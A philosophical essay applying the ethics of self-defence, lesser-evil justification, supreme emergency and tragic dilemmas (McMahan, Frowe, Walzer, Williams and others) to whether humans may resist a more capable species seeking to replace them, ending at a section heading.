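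Even this permission may not give the resisters what they want, which is to prevent the replacement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong thinks the workman may kill the engineer who is turning the trolley towards him, at least when this does not prevent the saving of the five. The permission is therefore most secure when a resister kills a replacer who threatens her personally and the replacement still goes ahead.

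The main difficulty is limiting the permission so that it does not also allow a starving person to eat a baby. Defenders can use a distinction that McMahan takes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Eating the baby is "opportunistic" killing, because the killer benefits from the baby's presence, whereas shooting an attacker is "eliminative" killing, because the shooter would have been just as well off if the attacker had never existed. Opportunistic killing is harder to justify, so the permission might be strong enough to justify eliminative killing but not opportunistic killing.

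McMahan answers with a case in which I am running from a murderer and come to a narrow, wobbly public bridge, where a woman is sitting in the middle enjoying the view. I can escape only by shaking the bridge until she falls to her death. I gain nothing from her presence, so the killing would be eliminative, but few people think I may do it. Quong replies that the bridge can hold only one person, so she has a prior claim to the space and I would be using something of hers. McMahan finds this strained, because sitting on a public bridge does not give her that kind of claim, and it would be wrong to shake her off even if I owned the bridge.

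McMahan's argument is the stronger one, but Quong's reply is also relevant to the replacers. Humans have a much stronger claim to the Earth than the woman has to the bridge. Replacers who killed humans to live there would be using something that belongs to them, which makes the killing itself harder to justify.

McMahan's other argument against the permission is about numbers. Many philosophers think it is harder to justify killing people on purpose than killing them as a side effect. If the permission is strong enough to let five villagers deliberately kill five airmen, it should also let them jam the bomb doors by a method that kills six bystanders as a side effect, but few people accept that. Similarly, if resisters may shoot a thousand replacers to save a thousand humans, they should also be allowed to save a thousand humans by cutting the power to a replacer hospital, even if this kills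 somewhat more than a thousand patients.

Frowe, in *Help!* (2026), rejects these prerogatives even to explain why people may refuse to make great sacrifices for strangers. She relies instead on limits to a person's duty to use herself as a means to benefit others. These limits are the same for everyone, so they do not depend on caring more about one's own life. They also explain why it would be wrong for others to force her to save them. This supports a human who refuses to work in the replacers' factories, but it offers much less to one whom the replacers do not want to use and who is in their way.

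### Turning the danger back

Killing the airmen might be easier to justify if it did not stop the rescue. McMahan imagines that the bombs have already destroyed the target and the debris is in the air. He thinks it would be wrong for the villagers to take control of the plane and use it as a shield, because that would be using the crew. He also rejects setting off an explosion that deflects the debris and destroys the plane, since five people in the path of a trolley may not save themselves with a bomb that kills five bystanders.

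McMahan is less sure what to think if the villagers' only defence is to deflect the debris into the plane. To test this, he imagines a trolley heading for five people on the main line, with a man on one side track and a woman on another. The man controls the switch and could send the trolley down his own track, but he sends it towards the woman. McMahan thinks this is permissible. If the woman can send it back along the man's track, McMahan thinks she may, even though the man did nothing wrong.

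If this is right, humans who blew the replacers' poison gas back towards the people who released it would have a better case than humans who released their own gas. The replacers' gas would already endanger someone, and the humans who blew it back would only change whom it endangered.

McMahan also considers whether soldiers have a professional duty to bear the harms of their own missions. Under a United States Army manual, soldiers are to accept some risk to protect civilians, but not so much that they fail in their mission or lose their lives. Even a promise by the replacers to run similar risks for humans would not easily show that humans may make them die.

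### Whether even jamming is wrong

Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that someone with a lesser-evil justification for harming one person to save others is ordinarily required to act on it. This principle casts doubt on McMahan's verdict on the bomb doors. We have a duty to rescue people when doing so does not demand too great a sacrifice, and turning the trolley requires no sacrifice from the engineer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frowe concludes that if morality requires the engineer to turn the trolley, it cannot also permit the workman to stop her, even by jamming her switch. Nor may he kill her to save himself once the five are safe, since she is not liable and her death would not be the lesser evil.

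Most philosophers who have discussed the engineer think she is permitted but not required to turn the trolley. Even if Frowe is right that she must turn it, the argument does not cover every replacement. It depends on a duty to rescue, and replacers who are safe and want more descendants are not rescuing anybody. They may be permitted to replace humanity without being required to, and humans may then be permitted to obstruct them, just as two shipwrecked sailors may each try for the same plank.

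If the replacers are running out of air, Frowe's argument applies fully. Someone defending the humans then has to deny that one person's duty always rules out another's permission to interfere. A prosecutor, for example, may have a duty to seek a conviction while the defendant is free to try to prevent it. But a court, unlike the trolley case, is designed to have two opposing sides. The workman's best argument is still that he would lose his whole life for people to whom he had no duty to give it.

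### Two sides that may both fight

Steinhoff argues that the airmen are liable, meaning that they have lost their right to life. He takes it as certain that the villagers may shoot. If the airmen still had that right, only an agent-relative permission could explain why the villagers may shoot, and he agrees with McMahan that no such permission exists. McMahan starts instead from the innocence of the airmen and concludes that the villagers may not shoot.

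Steinhoff also objects that McMahan demands a sacrifice from the villagers that he said they did not owe. Suppose a tiger is attacking me, and someone asks me not to shoot it because it will later eat a villain who would otherwise kill 20 people. That person is asking me to give up my life for those 20, even though nobody is asking me to commit suicide. This is a good objection to making the villagers wait for the debris. It is a weaker argument for shooting the airmen, because they have a right to life that a tiger lacks, and because jamming the bomb doors would also spare the villagers the sacrifice.

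Steinhoff holds that both sides may shoot. McMahan gives an example in which two people are each justified in trying to kill the other. Guards at the Colosseum tell two prisoners of war that both will die unless they fight to the death. The prisoners cannot toss a coin, and neither has more reason than the other to sacrifice himself. Each may fight because it is better for one to live than for both to die. McMahan calls this a "symmetrical defense case", and he once thought the case of the villagers and the airmen was another.

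The prisoners are permitted to fight only because nobody gains if they refuse. By contrast, five airmen and 100 civilians live if the villagers hold their fire, and the replacers live if humans lay down their weapons. Replacement would be more like the arena if both species would die unless one destroyed the other. Even then the cases would differ, because it would be impartially better for the replacers to survive, whereas neither prisoner's survival is better than the other's.

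### The liberty to resist

Thomas Hobbes gives an older account of how two sides can fight without either wronging the other. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that nobody can give up the liberty to resist those who come to kill him. He holds that a promise not to defend oneself is void, and that even a criminal whom the sovereign has justly condemned may fight the executioner. Max Stirner makes a similar point when he says that, against a tiger, he defends himself and not his right.

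I have a liberty to do something when I owe nobody a duty not to do it. Two strangers who notice the same banknote on an empty street are each at liberty to grab it, and neither wrongs the other by being faster. A claim-right is stronger, because it puts other people under a duty not to interfere. As Steinhoff explains, if self-defence were only a liberty, I would not wrong an attacker by fighting him, but he would not wrong me by fighting back. Steinhoff thinks we also have the claim-right, since a state that forbade us to defend ourselves would wrong us.

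A liberty cannot explain how humans may kill replacers who have kept their right to life. If a replacer has a right that I not kill her, I have a duty not to kill her, and so I have no liberty to do it. Hobbes avoids the problem by holding that where there is no common sovereign, everyone has a right to everything, even to one another's bodies. Stirner avoids it by dismissing rights. On either view the resisters wrong nobody, but the invaders in *Independence Day* wrong nobody either. So a resister who thinks the end of humanity would wrong the people who die in it cannot use either defence.

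The idea works better for milder resistance. The replacers have a right that I not shoot them, but it is hard to see why they should have a right that I stay where they can find me. A human who hides from them, or gets to the last lifeboat first, is like the stranger who grabs the banknote.

### Defending somebody else

Hobbes did not extend the liberty to resist the sovereign to people who fight only to protect someone else. He did allow rebels who faced death to join forces, because each was defending his own life. Most resisters would be in the same position as these rebels. Loyalty matters more for resisters who are not in danger. For example, if the replacers would let everyone over 70 die of old age, a woman of 80 who joined the resistance could not say that she was defending herself.

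If the replacers were liable to attack, a third party could normally help humans resist, because people who lose their right against attack normally lose it against anyone in a position to help the victim. But if humans have only an agent-relative permission to resist, it is not obvious that a third party shares it. McMahan thinks that such a permission does not pass from one person to another, because it depends on the defender's relation to the person defended, such as a mother's relation to her son or my relation to myself. It is even possible that a mother may defend her son against a justified threatener when he may not defend himself.

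The old woman therefore needs a permission of her own. If her grandchildren are on the list, she may have a strong one. If she is acting for strangers in Jakarta, her only tie to them is shared humanity, which is weaker than the tie between a brother and sister. She can hardly be permitted, then, to kill people whom a sister could not kill to save her brother. She might be permitted to jam the equipment, especially since so many lives are at stake.

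Steinhoff is more permissive. He thinks a special relation to the victims, including being their compatriot, can sometimes justify shooting down the bombers. Stephen Shalom objected that French civilians would then have been justified in joining the German air defences on D-Day to protect their neighbours from Allied bombs. Steinhoff replies that the invasion benefited the French, so they were unlike the neutral villagers. This reply does not apply to human resisters, because the humans who die in the replacement gain nothing from it. But Steinhoff's answer relies on the bombers being liable, so it does not help anyone who agrees with McMahan that they are not.

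Neutral parties have the weakest case for resisting. McMahan thinks that a disinterested bystander may not jam the bomb doors, because she would be letting 100 strangers die to save five. She might be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming them, though he doubts that she may kill them to do so. A third species with no ties to either side should therefore not sabotage a justified replacement on humanity's behalf. A replacer who had married a human would have a better reason to join the sabotage.

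### When some humans consent

The old woman may also be defending people who do not want her help. Several philosophers hold that we may not defend others who validly refuse, but this does not settle cases where the victims disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is beating his five adult children. Four of them tell you to stay out of it, and one asks for help. Most people think you may step in for the one. By the same reasoning, a vote by the collaborators cannot make it wrong to defend the resisters.

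Jonathan Parry instead leaves out the benefits to those who refuse defence when judging whether it is proportionate. Suppose a killer is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A grenade would stop him but also kill a bystander, and saving five lives is just enough to justify her death. If one of the five refuses to be saved, only four lives count towards justifying her death, so nobody may throw the grenade.

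In the case where the replacers are running out of air, sabotage would kill ten replacers for each human it saved. If 9.9 billion of the 10 billion humans freely accepted replacement, only the other 100 million would count. Sabotage would then kill 1,000 replacers for each human saved, which is 50 times the villagers' ratio. Resisters who could survive on an island would also not need to stop the replacers from taking the other continents.

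The resisters should still check who has consented. Young children cannot validly refuse protection, and their parents' willingness to die is not a reason to let the children die. People who have stopped fighting because they expect to lose have not refused to be saved.

### Choosing between methods

A resister may be permitted to defend herself and still use the wrong method. Philosophers usually test a method for proportionality, which compares the harm it does with the good it achieves, and for necessity, which compares it with other possible defences. Both tests are stricter when the people harmed are not liable. If a gang tries to murder me, I may kill several of them to save my life, but I may not kill several bystanders. Justified replacers, like the bystanders, are not liable, so resisters cannot discount their deaths on the ground that the replacers started the conflict.

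The traditional test of necessity allows the most effective method, as long as no equally effective one does less harm. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that this gives too much weight to effectiveness. Suppose ten murderers are about to kill 100 people. A rescuer can either kill all ten, which has a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone, or kill one murderer by a method that is certain to work but also kills two bystanders. The second method is surer and kills fewer people, yet McMahan thinks she must choose the first, because a small increase in the chance of success does not justify killing the bystanders.

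This makes it harder to argue that humanity may do anything to survive. If jamming the replacers' equipment has a 90 per cent chance of saving humanity, and bombing their cities has a 91 per cent chance, the resisters should jam the equipment. If jamming had only a 10 per cent chance, the case for bombing would be stronger, but the bombing would still have to be proportionate.

The resisters also cannot make violence necessary by throwing away the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who destroys his own Taser and then says he had to use his gun. Jonas Haeg thinks such earlier choices make defence harder to justify when the attacker is not culpable, and justified replacers are not culpable. If humans burned the only ship that could have taken them to another planet, or walked out of talks about a reserve, they would have a poor case for calling war their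 only remaining option.

### When resistance cannot succeed

The replacers are far more capable than humans, so the resisters would probably lose. In a case from Daniel Statman, a gang has surrounded Wayne's shelter and means to kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them, but the others will certainly kill him. Since shooting cannot save his life, it seems that it cannot be necessary and that Wayne should let them kill him without resisting. Statman thinks this implication is enough to refute any moral theory that has it.

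Statman's solution is that Wayne can still defend his honour. The gang treats him as someone they can kill at will, and by fighting he stands up for his moral status, even though he dies. Edmund Flanigan instead sees futile resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong, a protest that need not defend anything. William Bell (2026) suggests that such resistance might give the aggressors what they deserve.

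McMahan considers whether a victim may harm an attacker when doing so will not stop the attack. In his example, a murderer is holding down a lever to send a trolley at his victim. She can give him an intensely painful electric shock, but it will not make him let go. McMahan allows that the shock might be justified because the murderer deserves it, because it asserts her dignity, or because it deters future murders. He thinks that without any such reason, the shock would wrong even a murderer.

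This could help someone facing mistaken replacers. Justified replacers do not deserve to suffer, and they have not denied that humans have rights. A resister could still protest, since the replacers are about to infringe her right to life without her agreement. But killing a replacer to make that point would be much harder to defend than shooting one of Wayne's attackers, because the replacer still has a right to life. The resister would have to choose a protest that does little harm, such as refusing to leave home, blocking a road or broadcasting an accusation. If the protest really is futile, it does nothing to prevent the better outcome, so even someone who thinks that humans should give way has little reason to object.

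Resistance may also delay replacement without preventing it. McMahan imagines a woman who has one bullet and faces two murderers acting independently. If she shoots the first, the second will kill her a moment later. He thinks a moment of life is too small a gain to make the killing proportionate. Frowe disagrees. She argues that a person may surely kill a culpable attacker even if that person is certain to die of an illness the next day. The replacers are not culpable, so her example does not show that a resister may kill one of them to gain an extra day. Sabotage that gave 10 billion people another ten years without killing anyone would be far easier to justify.

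### From refusal to killing

The table ranks the main forms of resistance against justified replacers from easiest to hardest to justify. Each form also has to be necessary, so a resister should not use a more harmful method when a gentler one would work about as well.

| What the resister does | What would make it permissible | Verdict if the replacers are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | A limit on the sacrifices that others may demand | Permissible, unless perhaps the loss to others is extreme |
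| Hides, flees or protests peacefully | No duty to make the replacement easier | Usually permissible |
| Jams or disables equipment without hurting anyone | A threat to her own life or to people close to her, and a loss to others below McMahan's threshold | Permissible for McMahan; wrong for Frowe if the replacers are required to act |
| Pushes or restrains a replacer | The same, with no serious injury | Probably permissible where jamming is |
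| Turns the replacers' own weapon back on them | A permission to redirect an existing danger away from herself | Uncertain |
| Kills replacers who are carrying out the plan | Their liability, or an agent-relative permission to kill | Permissible for Steinhoff; for Quong, at least if it does not stop the rescue; wrong for McMahan and Frowe |
| Kills uninvolved replacers as a side effect | A much greater harm prevented | Wrong, since preventing the replacement is not the lesser evil |
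| Uses uninvolved replacers as hostages or shields | An even greater harm prevented | Wrong |

If the replacers are mistaken and therefore liable, humans may kill those who carry out the plan when nothing gentler would work. A raid that killed some of the replacers' children as a side effect would be permissible only if it saved far more people than it killed.

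## Whether resistance would be dirty hands or a tragic dilemma

If the replacers are wrong to think they may end humanity, a resister who kills one of them in necessary defence wrongs nobody. If the replacers are justified, they keep their right to life, and McMahan thinks it is wrong to kill them. A supporter of the resisters might grant that such a killing is wrong and insist that humans should do it anyway. The resisters would then have dirty hands, because they would do wrong in doing the right thing, and their supporter would have to explain how an act can be both.

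### The politician and the bombs

Walzer describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels, but terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. The authorities ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He believes torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order to save the people in the buildings.

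Walzer thinks the politician should not only feel terrible but also admit that he has committed a moral crime, because his willingness to admit it is the only evidence he can offer us that he is a good man. A utilitarian would say that he has nothing to admit, because a rule such as "never torture" sums up what has usually worked best. On this view, someone who breaks the rule for good reasons might even be proud of himself. Walzer replies that we do not treat moral rules like this. When we override one, we offer excuses as well as justifications. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he defends what he is doing to his mother but still calls it cruel.

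This claim goes further than saying that the politician infringed a right. The bystander who turns the trolley infringes the workman's right to life, and may owe his family something, but few people would call her a criminal.

Walzer's politician breaks a moral rule by authorizing a rebel's torture, but he does so for a better outcome. If nobody's life depended on the rebel's answer, the politician would have no case for torture. A resister who kills a justified replacer also breaks a moral rule, but by stipulation her success makes the world worse, so both the rule and the outcome count against her.

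The replacers fit Walzer's description much better. A replacer might think it abominable to kill people, give the order to end humanity because so much good will come of it, and regard herself as guilty for the rest of her life. If the replacers' plan is justified, she is Walzer's politician on a larger scale. Machiavelli, whom Walzer credits with first stating the paradox, wrote that "when the act accuses, the result excuses", and had in mind Romulus, who murdered his brother and founded Rome. The replacers can appeal to their result, but the resisters can do so only if they judge the result by what it does for humans, and they then need a reason for using that standard.

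### A leader's duty to her own side

One reason to resist might come from holding office. Suppose humanity has an elected president whose job is to look after humans, not to decide impartially which species should have the Earth. A defence lawyer who becomes convinced halfway through a trial that the prosecution ought to win is not allowed to start arguing for it. Similarly, the president might not be entitled to hand humanity over, even if the replacers have made a good case.

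Walzer came to think that a leader's duty goes further than this. In a later essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he argues that no government may put the life of its community at risk while any available action, even an immoral one, could reduce that risk. He calls this the "first task" of political leaders.

The encyclopedia entry raises the serious difficulty that a job creates moral duties only if morality in general supports the job. A Mafia hit man may have to murder informers to keep his position, but he has no moral duty to do so. Even the duties of a legitimate job can give way in an emergency. In the Tarasoff case, a counsellor at the University of California learned that a client planned to kill his former girlfriend. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, who did little, and the client killed her. A court later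 held that the counsellor should also have warned the woman or her family. The duty of confidentiality gave way to an ordinary duty to protect life. For Walzer's argument to work, an emergency must instead make the leader's special duty override the ordinary duty not to kill innocent people.

Nor can voters give the president a permission that they lack themselves. Hiring someone to collect a debt does not authorise him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will get the money back. If five villagers may not shoot down a plane whose crew have kept their right to life, electing a mayor to shoot it down for them does not make it permissible.

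The president's office does give her extra duties, within the limits that bind everyone. Suppose it is permissible to jam the replacers' equipment in a way that hurts nobody. A private citizen may stay at home instead, but the president probably has to order the jamming. However, her constituents include the collaborators, who don't want her to order it. Most resisters also hold no such office, so they cannot claim an official duty to shoot.

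### Supreme emergency

Walzer's best-known exception to the rules of war looks more promising. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, although this meant deliberately killing civilians, because it faced a "supreme emergency". According to *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin 2008), the danger in such an emergency must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, which Walzer later explained as a danger to a community's deepest values and collective survival. The civilians keep all their rights, and leaders are guilty of overriding them.

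According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer eventually decided that nothing less than the death of a community could justify dirty hands. The politician's order to torture the rebel would then no longer qualify. The end of humanity presumably meets the standard, since Walzer wrote that the death of a community is a greater loss than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself".

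The exception can apply even when acting on it leads to a worse outcome. In *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, Benbaji imagines that a great and evil state is about to exterminate a small, decent community, and that nobody else is in danger. The community's leaders can save it only by using weapons of mass destruction, which will kill more innocent people than they save. Benbaji points out that, as philosophers usually understand the exception, the leaders may use the weapons. The resisters need this kind of permission, which goes well beyond Quong's prerogative to defend one's own life because it covers attacks on people who threaten nobody.

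However, the state in Benbaji's example is evil, and so was Walzer's model, Nazi Germany. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would threaten everything decent in human life, as well as Britain's independence. He also asked whether a threat to one political community would be enough, and said yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". But he was still thinking of enslavement and massacre by people like the Nazis, whereas the replacers would run a kinder and more just world than ours.

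Whether the resisters face a supreme emergency depends on why such an emergency suspends moral rules. Christopher Toner suggests that we may set aside a moral principle when keeping it would tend to destroy morality itself, and Sandin thinks this is a reasonable interpretation of Walzer. A Nazi victory might have had that effect. The replacers would preserve morality and practise it better than we have, so on Toner's interpretation the resisters face no supreme emergency. They face one only if a threat to a community's physical survival is enough by itself to create one.

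Sandin looks at threats to survival that involve no villains. In his main example, poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new strain of flu is about to emerge among them. They don't know this, and there is no time to explain. Unless outsiders isolate the farmers or force them to take dangerous drugs, some of which will kill, the flu will nearly wipe out the outsiders' community. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine could stretch to cover this case, because a plague can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. He doubts that the doctrine is defensible in either case.

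The replacers fall between the Nazis and the farmers, since they threaten us on purpose but without malice. If we may override the rights of farmers who don't know they are dangerous, it seems we may also override the rights of replacers, who know exactly what they are doing. But people who would force the drugs on the farmers would probably do so because the drugs will harm a few villages and save a great many lives. In a war against the replacers, more lives would be at stake on their side than on ours.

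The one limit Walzer sets on what leaders may do in an emergency is that they must not cause an even worse disaster. If the replacers are safe and only want room for descendants, a human victory leaves the world much as it is now, which is worse than replacement but hardly a disaster. If 100 billion replacers are running out of air, a human victory kills ten of them for each human it saves and destroys their community. That is hard to fit within Walzer's limit.

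The suffocating replacers could also claim a supreme emergency. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that our enemies might use it too. If it does, humans and replacers may bomb each other's nurseries on the same grounds. Resisters who claim this permission could not then complain about what the replacers do with it.

### Whether a community can matter that much

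Walzer did not think individuals have this exemption. A man whose life is in danger may attack his attackers, but he may not kill bystanders to save himself. Walzer admitted he was not sure he could explain why communities have more latitude without crediting communal life with a transcendence he did not believe it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a mother struggling to keep her children alive in a slum could not claim the same necessity as a state.

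Sandin gives a counterexample to the view that the survival of communities matters much more than the survival of people. Suppose the only way to save our small community would kill an enormous number of people, but spread the deaths so thinly around the world that no other community was in danger. We might, for example, save a nation of one million by killing 50 million people, with no country losing more than one in a hundred. The view implies that we should go ahead, which is very hard to accept.

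Walzer has defenders. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, argues that his exemption is tightly limited and fits the rest of his moral thought. Reiner (2015), in *'Supreme Emergencies', Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, denies that Walzer puts communities above individuals. Reiner argues that each member has an interest of the highest order in the community's survival, because it shapes their identity and forms a moral world for them. This gives Walzer a better answer to the charge of transcendence. The answer would matter most if the replacers let a last generation live out their lives, because those people would still lose that moral world. But the people in Sandin's example also have an interest of the highest order in not dying, and there are 50 of them for each person saved.

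Whether a threat is to people's lives or only to their way of life also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Walzer for conflating the two. Even a fairly mild foreign occupation can do great damage to a country's way of life, but conquered peoples have often adapted, and some have flourished. Few of us think they would have been justified in massacring innocent people to avoid occupation. Williams's alien managers, who would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture, threaten only our way of life.

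The resisters could argue that survival sometimes overrides morality. This removes the paradox in dirty hands, because an act can then be morally wrong and still be what a person has most reason to do. The entry describes an argument between two prisoners in the Belsen concentration camp. A professor held that morality did not apply there because the need to survive had superseded it. Hanna Lévy-Hass, who recorded the argument in her diary, answered that this meant betraying one's principles to save one's skin. So even people in extreme danger can see the force of the appeal to survival and reject it. A resister who accepts it also gives up the claim that her resistance is morally right.

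Supreme emergency offers the resisters a narrow defence at best. It could apply if the replacers are in no danger themselves, would kill everyone and have ruled out coexistence, and if the resisters have no gentler option. Even then, it depends on giving a community's survival a weight that Walzer himself could not fully explain.

### "Three Worlds Collide"

Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a science-fiction novella about humans who get their hands dirty. The crew of a human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat their own conscious children. The far more advanced Superhappies cannot bear anyone's suffering, and they propose a bargain. Humans will lose the ability to feel pain and will start eating their own young, though only before the young are conscious. In return, the Superhappies will take up art and humour. Akon, the ship's commander, accepts.

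Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity goes through with the bargain. In the other, which he calls the true ending, the ship's Confessor takes over. His job is to stun anyone on board who goes mad, but he stuns Akon, whom he knows to be sane, because Akon is honest and would have kept his word. The ship then returns to the human colony of Huygens and blows up its star, which closes the aliens' route to Earth and the other human worlds.

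The crew gives the colony three hours and forty-one minutes' warning. The president of the colony's clearinghouse, who is running the evacuation, says that is too little time to save even a tenth of the planet's children, but that eight hours would be enough to save everyone. She demands nine and threatens to destroy the ship if she does not get them. Her Confessor stuns her. The crew members estimate that they kill fifteen billion people.

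At Huygens the crew kill only humans, who have threatened nobody and would have survived the bargain. They also mislead their victims through the president, who, rather than the crew, is trying to do a leader's duty to the people in her care. When she asks whether the aliens intend to wipe out humanity, the pilot tells her that the two species have incompatible values and that the aliens are good at biotechnology, and lets her draw the wrong conclusion.

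The crew's best defence is that the Superhappies' reforms would end humanity as surely as killing everyone, so they are sacrificing one planet to save the rest. That would put them back in the position of Walzer's politician, but only if we consider humans alone and treat reform as equivalent to death. Those are large assumptions, and the people of Huygens might well have preferred a painless life to none.

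Even this defence does not explain the refusal to wait. Suppose five more hours would have raised the chance of the Superhappies' arrival by 10 percentage points. The refusal makes sense only if reforming humanity would be more than ten times as bad as killing everybody on Huygens. If waiting would have raised the chance by only one percentage point, reform would have to be more than a hundred times as bad.

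Readers who commented on the previous chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, disagreed about the bargain. One could think of nothing better than the Superhappies' proposal, and another would have set off the explosion at once. A third suggested asking the Superhappies to switch pain off by default but let any adult turn it back on. If the aliens might have agreed to that, the crew had not reached the last resort, and their situation was not a supreme emergency.

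### When no option is right

Brian Orend accepts that supreme emergencies happen but denies that any choice made in one is justified. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, quotes his view that they are moral tragedies, in which every option "involves a severe moral violation". Leaders either murder the enemy's civilians or fail to protect their own from murder. On this view the resister does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense, because fighting is not the right choice, and neither is standing aside.

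Orend adds that people in such danger will fight by instinct, and he gives them prudential rules to follow, such as acting only as a last resort and publicly announcing their intentions. Sandin objects that countries have no instincts, and that if people really cannot help fighting, surrender was never an option. He also suspects that the rules are really moral ones. A resistance that scrupulously announced its sabotage plans in advance would be very easy to defeat.

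Whether anyone can be in a tragedy of this kind is a question of logic as well as experience. Suppose a mother can save her children from the replacers only by killing one who has kept her right to life. The following claims cannot all be true:

1. She ought to protect her children.
2. She ought not to kill the replacer.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
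5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

The first, second and fourth claims imply that she ought to do both things. The fifth then implies that she can do both, which contradicts the third. Someone who denies that there are true dilemmas will reject the first or second claim and say that one of the duties gives way. Bernard Williams rejects the fourth in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). He thinks each duty can bind her without her having a duty to do both.

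Williams supports this by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If I believe that a shop is open and then find its door locked, I drop the belief. But if I want both to stay in my home town and to take a job abroad, and I take the job, I may still miss the town years later. Williams thinks that a duty we do not act on can survive the decision in the same way. What remains, such as guilt or a need to make amends, is now usually called a moral remainder. He allows that this can happen even when a person is sure that she acted for the best.

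In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argues that a moral code can be consistent even if its duties sometimes conflict. She imagines a card game with two rules: black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but they are consistent in her sense because the cards could fall so that players can follow both rules throughout. "Protect your children" and "do not kill people who have kept their rights" are consistent in the same sense, since most parents never have to choose between them.

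Marcus concludes that we should arrange our lives and institutions so that these conflicts arise as seldom as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that politicians who plead necessity are unconvincing if they make no effort to change the circumstances that forced their choice. This applies most strongly to the replacers, who are wiser and more powerful than we are and who chose the plan that puts a mother's duties in conflict. If they could have waited, or offered a reserve, they share the blame for what she does.

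### Whether the resister is in a true dilemma

A person is in a dilemma only if she has a duty on each side. Many resisters are only permitted to defend themselves, not required to. If such a resister is forbidden to kill, she can avoid doing wrong by not killing, however badly that ends for her. The mother and the president are different because they have duties to protect others.

Those duties may have limits built into them. A father whose daughter needs a new heart may not kill a stranger to get one, and we do not think he fails her as a father by letting her die. If a parent's duty never extends to killing people who have not forfeited their rights, the mother has a best option, and her situation is terrible but not a dilemma. Her case is harder than the father's in one respect, because the replacer threatens the children, whereas the stranger has nothing to do with the daughter's illness.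 A parent may still have a duty to defend a child against someone who will kill her, even without a duty to get her somebody else's heart.

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), observes that two people can agree about what to do in a hard case and still disagree about whether doing it deserves approval, which concerns her more than whether there is a best option. In one example, a man has persuaded two women to have his children by promising each of them marriage. If it would be worse to abandon one of them, he ought to marry that one, but nobody should congratulate him for it. In a tragic dilemma, the agent has not brought the trouble on herself, but even a virtuous person's life will be marred by it. Hursthouse thinks that such a person can make the right decision, though what she does may be too terrible to call right.

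That describes the mother better than either "permitted" or "wrong". It also implies that how she acts matters, since a good person in her place would kill with horror, if at all, and would look for any way to avoid it. A resister who cheers as the replacers' ships burn is not in Hursthouse's tragic dilemma, even if she is fighting to protect the same children.

Martha Nussbaum finds the same thought in Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet is bound for Troy on Zeus's command when the goddess Artemis holds it in port. The seer announces that the ships can sail only if Agamemnon, their commander, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), Nussbaum argues that he may have had no better choice. If he refuses, he disobeys Zeus and his men starve, and his daughter may well die with them. The chorus still condemns him. On Nussbaum's reading, they blame him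 for how he acts once he has decided. He begins to talk as though the killing had become right and pious, and he has his daughter lifted over the altar like a goat.

Agamemnon sacrifices one of his own for a larger cause, so he resembles the collaborators more than the resisters. A collaborator who thinks humanity should give way might be right. But if he describes the deaths that will follow as a worthwhile sacrifice, he makes Agamemnon's mistake. The crew who destroyed Huygens also come close to making it. As the star is about to explode, the pilot raises his fist in triumph and shouts a toast to living and occasionally being unhappy.

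### What guilt can prove

Williams and Walzer both rely on the fact that decent people feel guilty after hard choices. Sceptics reply that people can feel guilty without being guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen thinks that a politician with supposedly dirty hands has done what he should by choosing the lesser evil, and that the idea of dirty hands is a confusion. People also regret many things that are not wrong, such as punishing a child by taking away a treat.

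Walzer anticipates some of this with an example about firing squads. An army may load some of the rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, Walzer is glad when the trick works, because it spares innocent men from feeling guilty. He then considers a soldier who believes that the prisoner is innocent but takes part anyway, for some overriding reason. Walzer argues that if the soldier seriously believes this, he will know that he is guilty, and the blanks will not comfort him.

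We could apply the same test to the resisters. Suppose ten saboteurs each press a button, and only one button is connected to the bomb. A saboteur who is comforted by not knowing which button it was probably did not believe that her victims had kept their right to life. But the test shows only what she believes, and she may be mistaken. For example, a person raised to think that all killing is murder would mistakenly feel guilty after shooting a man who was about to murder her children.

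The sceptics are right that guilt cannot establish wrongdoing, and a resister's anguish does not show whether she is in a tragic dilemma. Her anguish does not help her defenders either, since people can agonise over things they plainly should not have done. Walzer notices how easily leaders can abuse such feelings. He is suspicious of the "suffering servant", who sends others to their deaths and tells everyone how much he suffers for it, because such a man decides his own penalty. It is better to ask whether somebody else has a claim on the resister.

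### To whom a remainder is owed

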